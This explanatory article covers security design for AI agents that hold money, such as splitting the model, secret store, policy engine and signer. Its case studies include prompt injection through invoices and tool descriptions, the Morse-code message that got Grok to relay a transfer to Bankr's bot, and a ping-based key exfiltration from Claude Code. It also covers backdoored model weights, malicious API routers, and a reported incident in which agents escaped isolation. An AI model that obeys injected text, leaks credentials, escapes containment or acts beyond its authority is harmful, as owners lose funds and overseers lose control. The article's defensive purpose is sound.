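# Separating the model, wallet, secrets and signer in AI agents that handle money

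## What are the parts of an AI agent that handles money?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act. Some agents handle money by paying invoices, buying data or computing time, or trading cryptocurrency for an owner who does not check each transaction. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of such systems, defines an autonomous financial agent as software built on one or more language models that keeps assets or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions by itself without needing human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as blockchains, payment networks and exchanges. This definition excludes chatbots that only give financial advice and trading tools that wait for a person to confirm.

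An AI agent that handles money poses a security problem because it combines a language model, which an attacker can manipulate through the text it reads, with access to keys that can move money irreversibly. Engineers therefore try to divide the system so that an attacker who takes over one part does not get the others.

Suppose a firm holds $100,000 in a dollar stablecoin, a token that its issuer promises to redeem for dollars. The token is recorded on Ethereum, a public blockchain, or ledger maintained by many computers without a central operator. The firm keeps $95,000 in a treasury wallet and $5,000 in an operating wallet, each with its own key. An agent pays 20 known suppliers from the operating wallet, and one of them, a paper merchant, has emailed an invoice for $400.

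### One payment, step by step

The orchestrator, an ordinary program that sends prompts to the model and runs the model's tool calls, extracts the text of the invoice and sends it to the model with the firm's instructions. Both arrive as text in one input, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the firm's instructions from a sentence that somebody wrote into the invoice. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing text in the model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. Sambrook and Sovio (2026) point out in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* that an attacker who controls a tool server can also write instructions into the tool's description, which the agent reads before it opens any emails.

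The model replies with a proposed payment, which is text in a fixed format. The text names a tool and fills in its fields, for example with a supplier, an amount of $400 and an invoice number. The model cannot pay anyone by itself, because its replies have an effect only when the orchestrator acts on them.

The orchestrator parses the reply and calls the payment tool. To use the firm's email, its accounting system or a wallet service, it needs API credentials, which are strings that a service accepts as proof that a request comes from a particular customer. The service that issues a credential can usually limit what it permits and can cancel it. Telling the model to keep a credential confidential is a weak safeguard. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues that a model cannot serve as an enforcement point, and that reusable credentials belong outside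 both its context and any program state the agent can read. A divided system keeps these credentials in a secret store.

The policy engine is a program outside the model that allows or refuses each proposed transaction by fixed rules. It checks whether the payee is one of the 20 suppliers, whether the amount is under the cap, and whether the payment keeps the day's total under the limit. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) separates questions like these, which a rules engine can settle exactly, from questions that need judgement, such as whether a permitted counterparty is appropriate. An invoice for paper that never arrived could pass all three checks, because none of them covers delivery.

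The agent must also be unable to bypass the rules. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, states that its policy guarantee is void if the agent's software can call the signing functions directly.

The wallet infrastructure then builds the transaction. Sources use the word "wallet" differently. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) defines a wallet as the thing that manages keys and produces signatures, while ethereum.org's guide *Ethereum accounts* uses the word for an application through which a person works with an account. In a system that separates these two jobs, "wallet infrastructure" means the accounts, balances, permissions and services that build, track and broadcast transactions, and the "signer" is the component that can use the key.

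An Ethereum transaction has fields for the sender, the receiving address, an amount of ether (Ethereum's own currency), a fee limit, optional data, and a nonce, which is a counter that stops anyone from running the same signed payment twice. In a stablecoin payment, the receiving address is that of the token's contract, the program on the blockchain that records who owns how many tokens, and the amount of ether is zero. The supplier and the $400 appear only in the data field. As ethereum.org's *Transactions* shows with a real example, that field starts with four bytes, a9059cbb, which select the contract's "transfer" function, and continues with two 32-byte numbers for the recipient and the amount. If the token counts in millionths of a dollar, $400 becomes 400,000,000, or 17d78400 in the field's hexadecimal notation. A check that covers only the receiving address and the ether amount would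 therefore miss who is being paid and how much.

The signer receives this package and signs it with the operating wallet's private key. On Ethereum, a private key is a 64-digit hexadecimal number. Software computes a public key from it, then computes the account's address from a hash (a short mathematical fingerprint) of the public key. Nobody can work backwards from the address or public key to the private key. A signature combines the private key with one specific transaction, and any computer on the network can check the signature without learning the key. Changing the recipient or the amount afterwards makes the signature invalid.

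The tokens always stay on the ledger. Owning them means being able to produce signatures that the network accepts, so anyone who has the key to an ordinary account controls its money.

Finally, the wallet infrastructure sends the signed transaction to the network, where it joins a pool of pending transactions. A validator, one of the computers that maintain the ledger, includes it in a block, which becomes final after further rounds of agreement.

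| Part | Holds | Can do alone | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The text of the current task | Propose a payment, honest or not | Everyone who wrote text that it reads, and the services that carry its replies |
| Orchestrator | Task records and access to tools | Alter a proposal, or call any tool open to it | The model's replies and its own software libraries |
| Secret store | API keys and passwords | Use or release a credential | Correct identification of the caller |
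| Policy engine | Rules, supplier list, running totals | Block a good payment or approve a bad one | An accurate list, and no route around it |
| Wallet infrastructure | Addresses, balances, transaction counts | Build a wrong transaction, or hold one back | The signer, and accurate data from the network |
| Signer | The private key | Spend everything in the account | Genuine approvals from the policy engine |
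| Network | The shared ledger | Include, delay or order transactions | Honest behaviour by most validators |

The main difficulty is that the signer has more power than any other part inside the firm but the least information. It receives only a string of bytes and perhaps a message that another program approved them. The invoice, the supplier's history and the conversation with the model are all somewhere else.

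Published architectures do not always divide the parts this way. *SoK*, another survey of agents on blockchains (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), arranges them in four layers: application, agent, blockchain interaction and blockchain. It puts safety validation in the agent layer with planning, and transaction building in the same layer as signing. This works as a description of functions, but assessing security also requires knowing which functions share memory, because code that can read a process's memory can generally read all of it.

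### The undivided design

In the simplest arrangement, everything up to the network runs in one process. That process holds the model's context, the API credentials and the private key, and the steps above are function calls within it.

AI agents that handle money commonly run the wallet inside the agent's own process. *Wallet & Crypto*, from the documentation of the open-source agent framework ElizaOS, describes a built-in wallet that runs entirely this way. At runtime, the private keys are in environment variables, named settings that any code in the process can read. The framework also saves the keys to a configuration file that only the file's owner may open. This keeps out other users of the machine but not the agent, which runs as the owner. A template elsewhere in the ElizaOS documentation lists model-provider keys, chat tokens, database credentials and wallet private keys in one file.

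Other toolkits have done much the same. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports that uAgents, Fetch.AI's agent framework, writes an agent's identity key and wallet key unencrypted into a single file with default permissions. Sample code for AgentKit, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase's toolkit for giving agents wallets, includes a version that loads a private key from an environment variable. In *Using MCP with Web3*, a post on Google Cloud's blog, Delaroche (2025) wrote that most examples at the time showed an agent directly holding a key. Most cryptocurrency servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, required one. He recommended running an agent with a private key on one's own machine only for tests.

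An undivided system makes the $400 payment exactly as a divided one would, with fewer services to set up and pay for. But as Sambrook and Sovio note, any tool the agent can call can typically read the same files and settings as the agent. An injected instruction to open a file containing the key can therefore be enough to expose it.

Spending rules that run in the same process as the key do not help once a thief has copied the key. ElizaOS, for example, has a signing policy that by default caps a transaction at 0.1 ether and allows 10 transactions an hour and 50 a day. The thief can avoid these limits by signing on another computer, where the policy code does not run.

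Several of these suppliers also offer designs that separate the parts more. ElizaOS documents a remote signing service that keeps keys in a host process and accepts unsigned transactions from agents in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access. Coinbase recommends a hosted wallet, which the agent reaches with API credentials. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, divides its AgentCore Payments service further. Its documentation lists a store for provider credentials, a manager that coordinates payments, a wallet, and a payment session with time and spending limits.

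As the setup guide for Base, an Ethereum-based network, says, an agent that uses Coinbase's hosted wallet "never touches private keys directly". But the guide also has the developer put the Coinbase credentials in the agent's settings file, and an attacker who copies them may be able to order payments without the private keys.

Holding an API credential instead of a private key is still an improvement, because the provider can cancel the credential. Nobody can cancel the private key of an ordinary account, so an owner who suspects theft has to move the money to a new account before the thief does. The size of the improvement depends on what the credential permits. ElizaOS has an export function that returns the raw private keys to a caller with a valid token and an explicit confirmation, so a stolen token is as dangerous as stolen keys.

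### Stealing a key and misusing it

An attacker can get the firm's money in two quite different ways, and the defences against them have little in common.

One way to steal the firm's money is to copy the key. After copying it once, the thief can sign anything from anywhere, without further contact with the agent. The thief can also take any money the firm later adds to the account. The supplier list and the daily limit do not stop the thief if they exist only in the firm's own software.

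An attacker can also get the key's rightful holder to misuse it. Suppose the attacker hides an instruction in the paper merchant's invoice, the model proposes sending $400 to the attacker's address, and every later component processes that proposal as designed. The key never leaves the signer, and the signature is valid. Security engineers call a component in this position a confused deputy, because it has legitimate authority and someone without that authority gets it to act on their behalf. The attacker has to work through the firm's own system and can take only what that system will approve. A policy engine with its own list of supplier addresses would stop this payment.

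Storing the key more securely protects against theft but not misuse. Sambrook and Sovio, who work on signing devices that never release their keys, acknowledge that once a valid session exists, the device will sign a request injected by an attacker as readily as one the operator intended, so the attack moves from "read the key" to "convince the agent to invoke the key." A policy engine in front of the signer, meanwhile, does nothing about a copied key. Misuse can also lead to theft, for instance when an injected instruction makes the agent call an export function.

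For most users, Delaroche prefers an agent that only drafts transactions. The user's own wallet displays each draft for the user to sign or decline, so the agent has no key to lose. The user could still approve a harmful transaction without understanding it. This is a real risk, since *Transactions* describes the data field as opaque and extremely difficult to verify by eye, though wallets are starting to translate these fields into plain language. For the firm with 20 suppliers, signing every invoice by hand would remove most of the reason for having an agent.

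### Why a mistaken payment is hard to undo

Both harms would matter less if the firm could get its money back, which it often can with cards and bank accounts. The bank that issued a card can decline a suspicious charge, and the cardholder can dispute one afterwards. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels (2025) describe banks as a chokepoint because ordinary money has to pass through them, which lets banks and their regulators halt a transfer, freeze an account and often reverse a payment that went to the wrong recipient. A refund still depends on the type of payment and on how quickly someone notices the problem.

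A public blockchain has no institution in that position. Before a validator includes the $400 transaction in a block, the firm could try to replace it with another that has the same nonce, because the network executes only one transaction per nonce for each account. The firm usually has only seconds to do this. Once the block is final, ethereum.org estimates that changing it would take an attack on the whole network costing many billions of dollars. The firm can still ask the recipient to return the money, but a thief will refuse.

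Algithami contrasts blockchain transactions with web services such as a weather feed, where an error does little harm. That contrast is too sharp for a payments agent, because an agent with access to a bank's payment service can also do expensive damage. Unlike with a blockchain transaction, though, someone at the bank may still be able to stop or undo the damage.

Stablecoins fall in between. Marino and Juels note that the contracts behind them can let the issuer block addresses and freeze or confiscate funds, and that exchanges can intervene where people convert tokens into ordinary money. The firm in the example therefore has some chance of recovering its $400, which it would not have with ether. The issuer would need to act before the thief swaps the tokens for something else, and freezing the thief's balance does not by itself return the money. A firm that pays this way should plan to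 catch a bad payment before the signer signs it.

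## Why does dividing a system limit the damage of a break-in?

Designers divide a system on the assumption that an attacker will eventually take over part of it. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, and that people who tested general-purpose computers by trying to break in had always succeeded. They proposed eight design principles to make flaws rarer and less serious, and advised treating them as warnings rather than absolute rules.

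Under the principle of least privilege, every program runs with only the privileges its job requires. A program that extracts text from invoices does not need a private key, so it should have no access to one. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that this principle also helps auditors, who have fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege.

Under separation of privilege, a lock needs two keys held by different people or programs, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. Banks use this arrangement for safe-deposit boxes.

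Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every protected object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Designers should also be cautious about reusing the results of earlier checks. If the firm removes a supplier from its approved list at noon, any approval for that supplier that the policy engine stored at eleven must stop working.

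### Authority from two sources

Least privilege does not stop a program from misusing privileges it needs. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, described how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users ran a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the records.

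The code that wrote the output had been correct until somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. After that, the compiler had authority from both the user and its own permission, and it could not specify which it was using for a given file. Hardy's remedy was a capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and grants access to it. To have the compiler write to the billing file, the user would have had to pass it a capability for that file, which he did not have.

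A payment service has the same defect if it uses the firm's authority to pay any address the agent supplies. Paying only addresses on the firm's supplier list removes much of this danger, if the finance staff maintain the list and the agent cannot change it.

### How OpenSSH's login server works in two parts

Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, applied least privilege inside a single program, the OpenSSH server, which lets users log in to a remote computer over an encrypted connection. The server needs the password database, the power to start a session for any user, and the host key, a private key that proves the machine's identity. Earlier versions ran all the code that handled a connection with superuser privileges, which give unrestricted control of the machine, so a flaw in the code that reads network packets could give a stranger the same control.

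The divided server handles each connection with two processes: a monitor that keeps superuser privileges and a worker that does not. A login proceeds as follows.

1. The monitor starts the worker, which switches to an otherwise unused user identity and can see only an empty directory. The worker handles everything that arrives from the network.
2. To prove the server's identity, the worker sends the monitor a hash of the values that the client and server have exchanged. The monitor signs the hash with the host key and returns only the signature. The worker can make this request once before the user logs in.
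3. The worker passes on the user's name and then the password. The monitor checks them and replies only whether they are valid.
4. After the monitor has accepted the login, the worker hands over the state of the connection and exits. The monitor starts a new worker with that user's privileges and no others.
5. The new worker can still request a few privileged operations, such as opening a terminal.

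At each stage the monitor accepts only a short list of requests, and it shuts down if it receives any other.

An attacker who takes over the first worker can therefore use the host key but cannot copy it. According to MIT CSAIL's lecture notes *Privilege separation in OpenSSH*, the attacker could impersonate the server in another connection, but not in future ones, because each needs a signature over fresh random values. A payment signer has no such protection. One signature on a token transfer can empty a wallet, so something must check what each signature authorises.

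Provos and colleagues found that the split would have contained all five of the known flaws they examined in OpenSSH and its libraries. One was in zlib, a compression library from other developers, so no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. About 68% of the code, including libraries, ran without special privileges. They estimated from this that two thirds of future programming errors would give an attacker no extra privileges, on the rough assumption that errors occur evenly throughout the code. Splitting OpenSSH meant changing about 950 of its 44,000 existing lines and adding about 3,000. The split had no noticeable effect on speed, with a compressed login taking 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775.

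Flaws in privileged code remain dangerous even when a program is divided. The release notes for OpenSSH 9.8 (2024) describe a race condition, a flaw that depends on the timing of events. Despite privilege separation, an attacker could use it to run code with superuser privileges on some Linux systems. In the laboratory, the attack took an average of six to eight hours of continuous connections. The same release moved the code that listens for connections into its own, much smaller program and made privilege separation mandatory. Miller (2024) wrote in *Splitting sshd* that the developers ultimately wanted all the privileged code in a separate program from the unprivileged code.

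*SoK: Software Compartmentalization* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 211 research efforts and 61 widely used systems and concluded that dividing software into isolated parts was still not mainstream practice. It distinguishes a sandbox, which protects the rest of a system from an untrusted part, from a safebox, which protects a trusted part from the rest. An agent that pays bills needs a sandbox around the model and its tools and a safebox around the signer. In both cases, the system has to validate what crosses the boundary, because poor validation produces confused deputies, which are trusted parts that misuse their authority on an attacker's behalf.

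*Parallax* (2026) applies the OpenSSH split to AI agents, with an unprivileged reasoning process that communicates with a privileged execution engine through a defined interface. It claims that an attacker who exploits the reasoning process cannot execute actions. This is true of direct execution, but the reasoning process is there to request actions, so an attacker who controls it can request harmful ones. The damage depends on which requests the interface allows.

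### Blast radius as a graph

The blast radius of a component is everything an attacker can reach or spend after taking it over. A directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows called edges, makes this precise. Each component, credential and account is a point. A control edge from A to B means whoever takes over A also gets B, as when a process can read a file containing a key. A request edge from A to B means whoever takes over A can only send requests to B, which carries out those that pass a check.

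An attacker who breaks into A also controls everything that can be reached from A through control edges. The blast radius of A is this whole set, plus only those actions that the checks permit on request edges leaving it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines the term similarly, as what one mistake or compromise can reach before the system must make a new authorisation decision. It lists "services willing to act on its behalf" among the things that determine an agent's radius.

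Suppose the firm's undivided agent has a tool for running commands and keeps both wallet keys in one settings file. The divided version uses a secret broker, a service that holds credentials, hides them from the agent, and makes authenticated calls on its behalf.

| Connection | Undivided agent | Divided agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model to orchestrator | Control, through the command tool | Request, from a short list of tools |
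| Orchestrator to API credentials | Control | Request to the secret broker, which returns only results |
| Orchestrator to operating key | Control | Request, through the policy engine to the signer |
| Orchestrator to treasury key | Control | None |

In the undivided agent, control edges lead from the model to the orchestrator and on to the credentials and both keys, so a single prompt injection can give an attacker access to both wallets. In the divided agent, no control edge leaves the model. An attacker who manipulates the model can use the listed tools and request payments to the 20 suppliers within the limits. The attacker can still do harm, for instance by having the agent pay a false invoice from a real supplier.

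An attacker who controls the policy engine can do more damage than one who controls the model. Because the signer acts on the policy engine's approvals, the attacker can get a signature on any transfer from the operating wallet, unless the signer applies its own checks.

Some request edges are also control edges, because the check permits a request that returns a secret, such as ElizaOS's key export, or one that changes the rules. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, finding out whether a user named O'Hara can access a file also requires asking whether he may change the file's permissions, whether he may change who can change them, and so on. Similarly, the supplier list does not limit an orchestrator that can add suppliers to it.

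A check is also weak if an attacker can persuade the checker to approve a request. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models groups of agents in which a compromise spreads through persuasion as well as through shared credentials and tools. A compromised agent sends another agent a request with a pretext that makes it look authorised. With some probability, the receiving agent complies, using its own legitimate permissions, and can then spread the compromise further. A check therefore gives much less protection when a language model decides whether to accept a request than when a program applies fixed rules.

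Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, quantify how a compromise spreads through credentials. They give each service a weight for the impact of losing it, and each possible starting point *x* a probability *p(x)* of compromise. The blast radius *B(x)* is the total weight of all services that an attacker can reach from *x*. The sum of *p(x)* × *B(x)* over all starting points is an upper limit on the expected damage. They tested the method on service traffic derived from recorded traces, with invented risk figures. Dividing the services into as many as six domains, each with its own source of credentials, cut the expected damage by up to 36% compared with a single domain. This figure assumes that compromises happen independently.

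### Separate containers under one administrator

A container is a process that runs with its own file system and restricted access to the rest of the machine. The firm might run its orchestrator, policy engine and signer in three containers. If one administrator account can replace the software in all three, the graph has a control edge from that account to each container. Anyone who steals the account can then control all three, so the containers are not separate compartments.

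Other shared parts have the same effect. Containers on one machine typically share an operating-system kernel, and a flaw in the kernel can let an attacker escape from any of them. All three may accept credentials from one issuer, which Taipale and Lainio note is possible even for services on separate network segments. The firm may also use a single deployment pipeline, the automated system that builds and installs new versions of its software. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism calls for as few shared mechanisms as possible, because each is a potential path between users.

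A path of control to the signer can start at the agent itself. If the agent also helps with programming and can change the signer's source code without review, control edges lead from the agent to the code, then to the build pipeline, and then to the signer. This path exists even if the agent's container has no network connection to the signer's.

Shared parts also invalidate the calculation that makes division look safe, because it assumes that the parties are compromised independently. Suppose a transfer from the treasury needs signatures from any two of three parties, and an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each party in a given year, independently of the others. The probability of compromising at least two is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 (exactly two) plus 0.01³ (all three), or about 0.03%, compared with 1% if the treasury had only one signer.

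If there is also a 0.5% chance of an event that compromises all three parties at once, such as the theft of a shared administrator account, the total risk becomes 0.5% + 99.5% × 0.0298%, or about 0.53%. The shared event accounts for 94% of that. A lone signer exposed to the same event would fail with a probability of about 1.5%, so requiring two signatures now reduces the risk less than threefold, compared with more than thirtyfold without the shared event.

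Protecting each party better achieves little at this point. Halving each party's own risk lowers the total from 0.53% to 0.51%, while halving the shared risk lowers it to 0.28%. The percentages are only illustrative, but the shared cause will account for most of the total risk whenever it is much more likely than two separate break-ins.

### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, three universities and other organisations, applies the older principles to AI agents in general. It argues that designers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce security outside it, much as an operating system does with the programs it runs.

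In the paper's threat model, an attacker controls some of what the agent reads, such as webpages, documents or the output of tools, and tries to make the agent misuse its access or leak data. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals and has not broken into the protective software. The paper makes no assumptions about how the model behaves, so the same defences must protect against its mistakes, any misaligned goals and its attacks on the protective software. A forbidden action that the system blocks does not count as a security violation, whatever led the model to attempt it.

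The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for this guarantee to hold. The paper includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor, which permits or rejects each action. It generally leaves out tools and their output. Following the graph's control edges backwards from these components reveals the rest of the trusted computing base. For the firm, this adds the administrator accounts, the deployment pipeline and anyone who can edit the supplier list.

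The paper analyses eleven attacks on real agent products. It classes all eleven as failures to control the flow of information, with six also involving excessive privileges and three also involving incomplete mediation. In one, an instruction hidden in a code file could make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, read API keys and send them out with "ping", a command for testing network connections. Many commands that could send data to unknown domains needed human approval, but ping did not. The attacker received the stolen data through the address lookup that ping makes before it contacts another machine. Because the analysis is retrospective, it shows how the principles could have stopped known attacks, but not how well a system built on them would resist new ones.

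The paper accepts that making the model itself more robust can greatly reduce successful attacks. But it argues that defences within the model cannot be the only barrier, because a model's behaviour can vary between runs and attackers adapt their inputs to it.

Another objection is that a capable enough agent will break out of any confinement. The paper discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents used a shared package service to get around their isolation, then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It attributes the incident to gaps in mediation and excessive access, and argues that the incident does not show containment to be inherently ineffective. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether a firm can build a system without such gaps. The paper concedes that this is difficult, especially when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. A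 signer that handles one kind of payment is more promising because it can be small enough for people to inspect thoroughly.

Enforcing a policy correctly also does little good if the policy is wrong. General-purpose agents receive their tasks in ordinary language, and the paper treats reliably translating such instructions into formal rules as an unsolved problem. The firm's task is easier because its staff can write down 20 payees and a few spending limits.

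## What can go wrong in the model and on the way to it?

Suppose the paper merchant's invoice is genuine, but the firm's orchestrator receives a proposal to send the $400 to a stranger's address. Somebody may have hidden an instruction in text that the model read, or tampered with the model's weights, the numbers, set in training, that determine its replies. A service between the model and the orchestrator may have altered a correct reply. The model may also have taken a step the firm had not authorised, without any attack.

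Each of these cases can produce a well-formed payment request, so the orchestrator cannot determine from the proposal alone which one occurred. The firm still has to distinguish them when it chooses defences, because a defence against one may do nothing against another.

### The Morse code message to Grok

Bankr is a cryptocurrency trading service whose bot accepts commands in ordinary language, including in public posts on the social network X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. One of these wallets belonged to the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which replies to people who mention it. On 4 May 2026, someone got 3 billion DRB, a cryptocurrency token, out of that wallet by sending Grok a message.

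CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* pieces together four steps from posts on X.

1. Grok's wallet received a Bankr Club Membership NFT, a unique token that gave the wallet wider powers to transfer funds within Bankr. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker sent it as a gift.
2. The attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code.
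3. Grok decoded the message and published the result, a plain-English request to send the tokens, with a tag that alerted Bankr's bot.
4. Bankr's bot treated Grok's post as a command from the wallet's owner and broadcast the transfer.

The last step is the easiest to confirm. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* identifies the transaction in block 45,543,997 of the Base network's ledger. The attacker deleted the original message, so its exact wording is uncertain. Estimates of the tokens' value range from about $150,000 to $200,000, the figure given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026).

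Grok and Bankr's bot each acted as a confused deputy. Grok published a stranger's words under its own account, and the bot obeyed them because they came from that account. Bankr's team said afterwards that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet." In practice, anyone who could get Grok to repeat a sentence had the same power, without stealing a private key. The membership token made this worse because anyone can send a token to a blockchain address without the owner's consent, so an outsider could widen the wallet's permissions.

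Bankr's developer, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said an earlier version of the bot ignored all replies from Grok, to stop one language model from passing injected instructions to another. The developers lost this block when they rewrote the bot, and have since added a stronger one. The new block stops Grok from relaying commands, but any other account run by a language model could still relay them in the same way. A list of permitted recipients would have stopped the transfer whoever wrote the command. CryptoSlate notes that Bankr's documentation describes such lists.

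The attacker quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them. 0xDeployer later said 80% of the funds had come back. A group from the token's community, the DRB Task Force, called the transfer outright theft and said the attacker had offered the 80% only after members obtained his personal details. The remaining 20% was still in dispute at the time of BeInCrypto's report. The recovery therefore seems to have depended on identifying the attacker, which a firm cannot count on.

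### The disputed cause of the 14-wallet breach

On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 wallets. It halted transactions and promised to reimburse all losses. There is little evidence that this was a repeat of the Grok incident, though several accounts describe it as one.

Yu Xian, the founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, attributed the breach to misplaced trust between Grok and Bankr's bot. In his post, which appears in The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026), he credits the explanation to a reply from the bot's account on X. Bankr also uses that account for company announcements, so it is unclear whether an investigator had established the cause or a language model had generated a plausible answer.

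Bitcoinist (2026) suggests that the attacker obtained private keys by other means, because one victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, found no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account. This is weak evidence too, since a command injected through X would not require a login either. Bankr told victims to abandon the affected wallets, create new ones on a clean device and check for malware. This advice is consistent with stolen keys, but it is also a sensible precaution when the cause is unknown.

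The losses are uncertain as well. The Merkle gives at least $170,000, while Bitcoinist reports that three addresses linked to the attacker held $440,000. Until someone publishes a proper investigation, the breach should not count as a second case of prompt injection. The cause matters because a recipient list in Bankr's software could stop an injected command but not a thief who had copied the keys.

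### Tampered weights

An attacker who changes the model itself can make it act maliciously without hiding instructions in an invoice. *Beware EviLLM* (2026), which examines attacks on AI code generation, notes that people can fine-tune an existing model (train it further on selected examples) to respond maliciously to certain prompts. It cites PoisonGPT, a demonstration of a deliberately altered model.

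In the firm's case, a tampered model might process every invoice correctly until one contained a particular reference number, and then substitute the attacker's address. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would find none. Testing would reveal the problem only if a test included that reference number.

*Beware EviLLM* also cites WormGPT, FraudGPT and similar products as evidence that criminals already build and host malicious models. But people who buy these products know what they are getting, and use them to write malware and fraudulent emails. Getting a victim to rely on a tampered model is a different crime, so the products show that the technique is feasible, not that it is common.

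A firm that runs a downloaded model can compare the file's hash with the one its publisher lists. This detects changes made after publication, but it does not help if the publisher is dishonest or somebody altered the model before then. A firm that uses a model over the internet cannot make this check and has to trust the provider.

### Routers that read and rewrite replies

Many agents reach their model through an API router, a service that accepts requests at one address and forwards them to any of several model providers. Customers get one credential and one bill, and the router can switch providers when one fails.

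The router has to read the traffic to do this. The orchestrator's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second one to the provider and holds the whole prompt and reply as plain text in between. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, point out that the agent cannot tell whether the response it receives is exactly what the provider sent. A malicious router could therefore replace the paper merchant in the model's proposal with somebody else, even though the model worked correctly.

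In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 routers to find out how often this happens. They bought access to 28 from shops on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They also sent decoy secrets through the routers to detect whether anyone else used those secrets.

| Behaviour | Routers |
|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into replies | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) |
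| Used triggers to evade detection | 2 |
| Touched the researchers' decoy credentials for Amazon's cloud | 17 |
| Took ether using the researchers' private key | 1 |

About 2% of the routers injected malicious code. The researchers drew their sample from online marketplaces and free listings, so this is not an estimate for established commercial services. The figure may also be too low for the routers tested, because a router can delay the injection until a particular tool name or keyword appears, or until a customer has made a certain number of requests. A limited test may never meet the condition. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) adds that counting bad routers does not show what agents do with the altered replies.

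A router with an honest operator can also expose its customers if it is poorly secured. Liu and colleagues set up weakly secured decoy routers, which processed 2 billion billed tokens (words or fragments of words). The traffic revealed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The researchers also saw 401 sessions in "YOLO mode", in which an agent acts without asking its user for approval, so anyone controlling the router could have run commands on the user's machine immediately.

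Xie and colleagues also evaluated three defences that a customer can run without the provider's help: a policy gate that blocks anything its rules do not allow, a screen for unusual replies, and a permanent log of replies. They report that an attacker can evade all three. For instance, a router can change an installation command so that it fetches a malicious package whose name resembles the real one's. A rule that checks only the website's domain would let the command through. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* also notes that lists of allowed commands, and reviews by a second language model, assume that the provider's reply arrived unaltered.

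These criticisms apply mainly to programming agents, which may need to run almost any command. The firm's supplier list is a stronger check because it rejects a stranger's address whether the address came from the model, an invoice or a router. But a router could change $400 to $900, or replace one approved supplier with another, and the altered proposal might pass.

### Sealing the router

Xie and colleagues built a router called AEGIS that prevents its operator from reading or changing the traffic. It uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The hardware can also sign a statement containing a hash of the program in the TEE, so someone elsewhere can check which program is running. This process is called attestation.

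A request passes through AEGIS as follows.

1. Before using the router, the customer inspects the published source code of the part that runs in the TEE, builds it, and records the resulting hash. A public log shows whether the operator has published the same version to everyone.
2. When the orchestrator connects, a small program on the customer's side asks the TEE for an attestation. It checks the hardware maker's signature, the hash, and that the statement is fresh and belongs to this connection.
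3. Only after these checks does the program send the prompt, encrypted so that only the TEE can read it.
4. The operator's ordinary software chooses an account with a model provider. It can name a provider but cannot supply an internet address, because the TEE contains a fixed list of destinations.
5. The TEE forwards the prompt unchanged and returns the reply unchanged. The operator receives usage figures for billing.

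In the researchers' tests, all four kinds of router attack succeeded against an ordinary design and failed against AEGIS. For small requests, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 3.7 for the same relay without the TEE. A call to a model takes about a second, so the added delay is not a serious objection.

The relay has only 851 lines of code, because billing, account selection and everything else that does not need the text stays outside the TEE. This makes inspection practical, though it can still miss faults. Codex found eight of the ten faults that the researchers planted in the code, and Claude Code found all ten. The researchers treat this as preliminary evidence that programming agents can review such a small relay.

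AEGIS assumes an honest provider and model. If an injected instruction leads the model to propose a bad payment, AEGIS delivers that proposal unchanged. The operator can refuse or interrupt requests and can see the size and timing of messages. Researchers have reconstructed text from the lengths of the pieces in which a reply arrives, and AEGIS does not disguise those lengths. It also depends on the hardware being secure, and attackers have broken some TEEs by measuring side effects of their operation.

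If the firm uses only one model provider, a simpler option is to connect to it directly. The firm would lose the convenience of switching providers, but no router could then rewrite its payments.

### A model that spent somebody else's tokens

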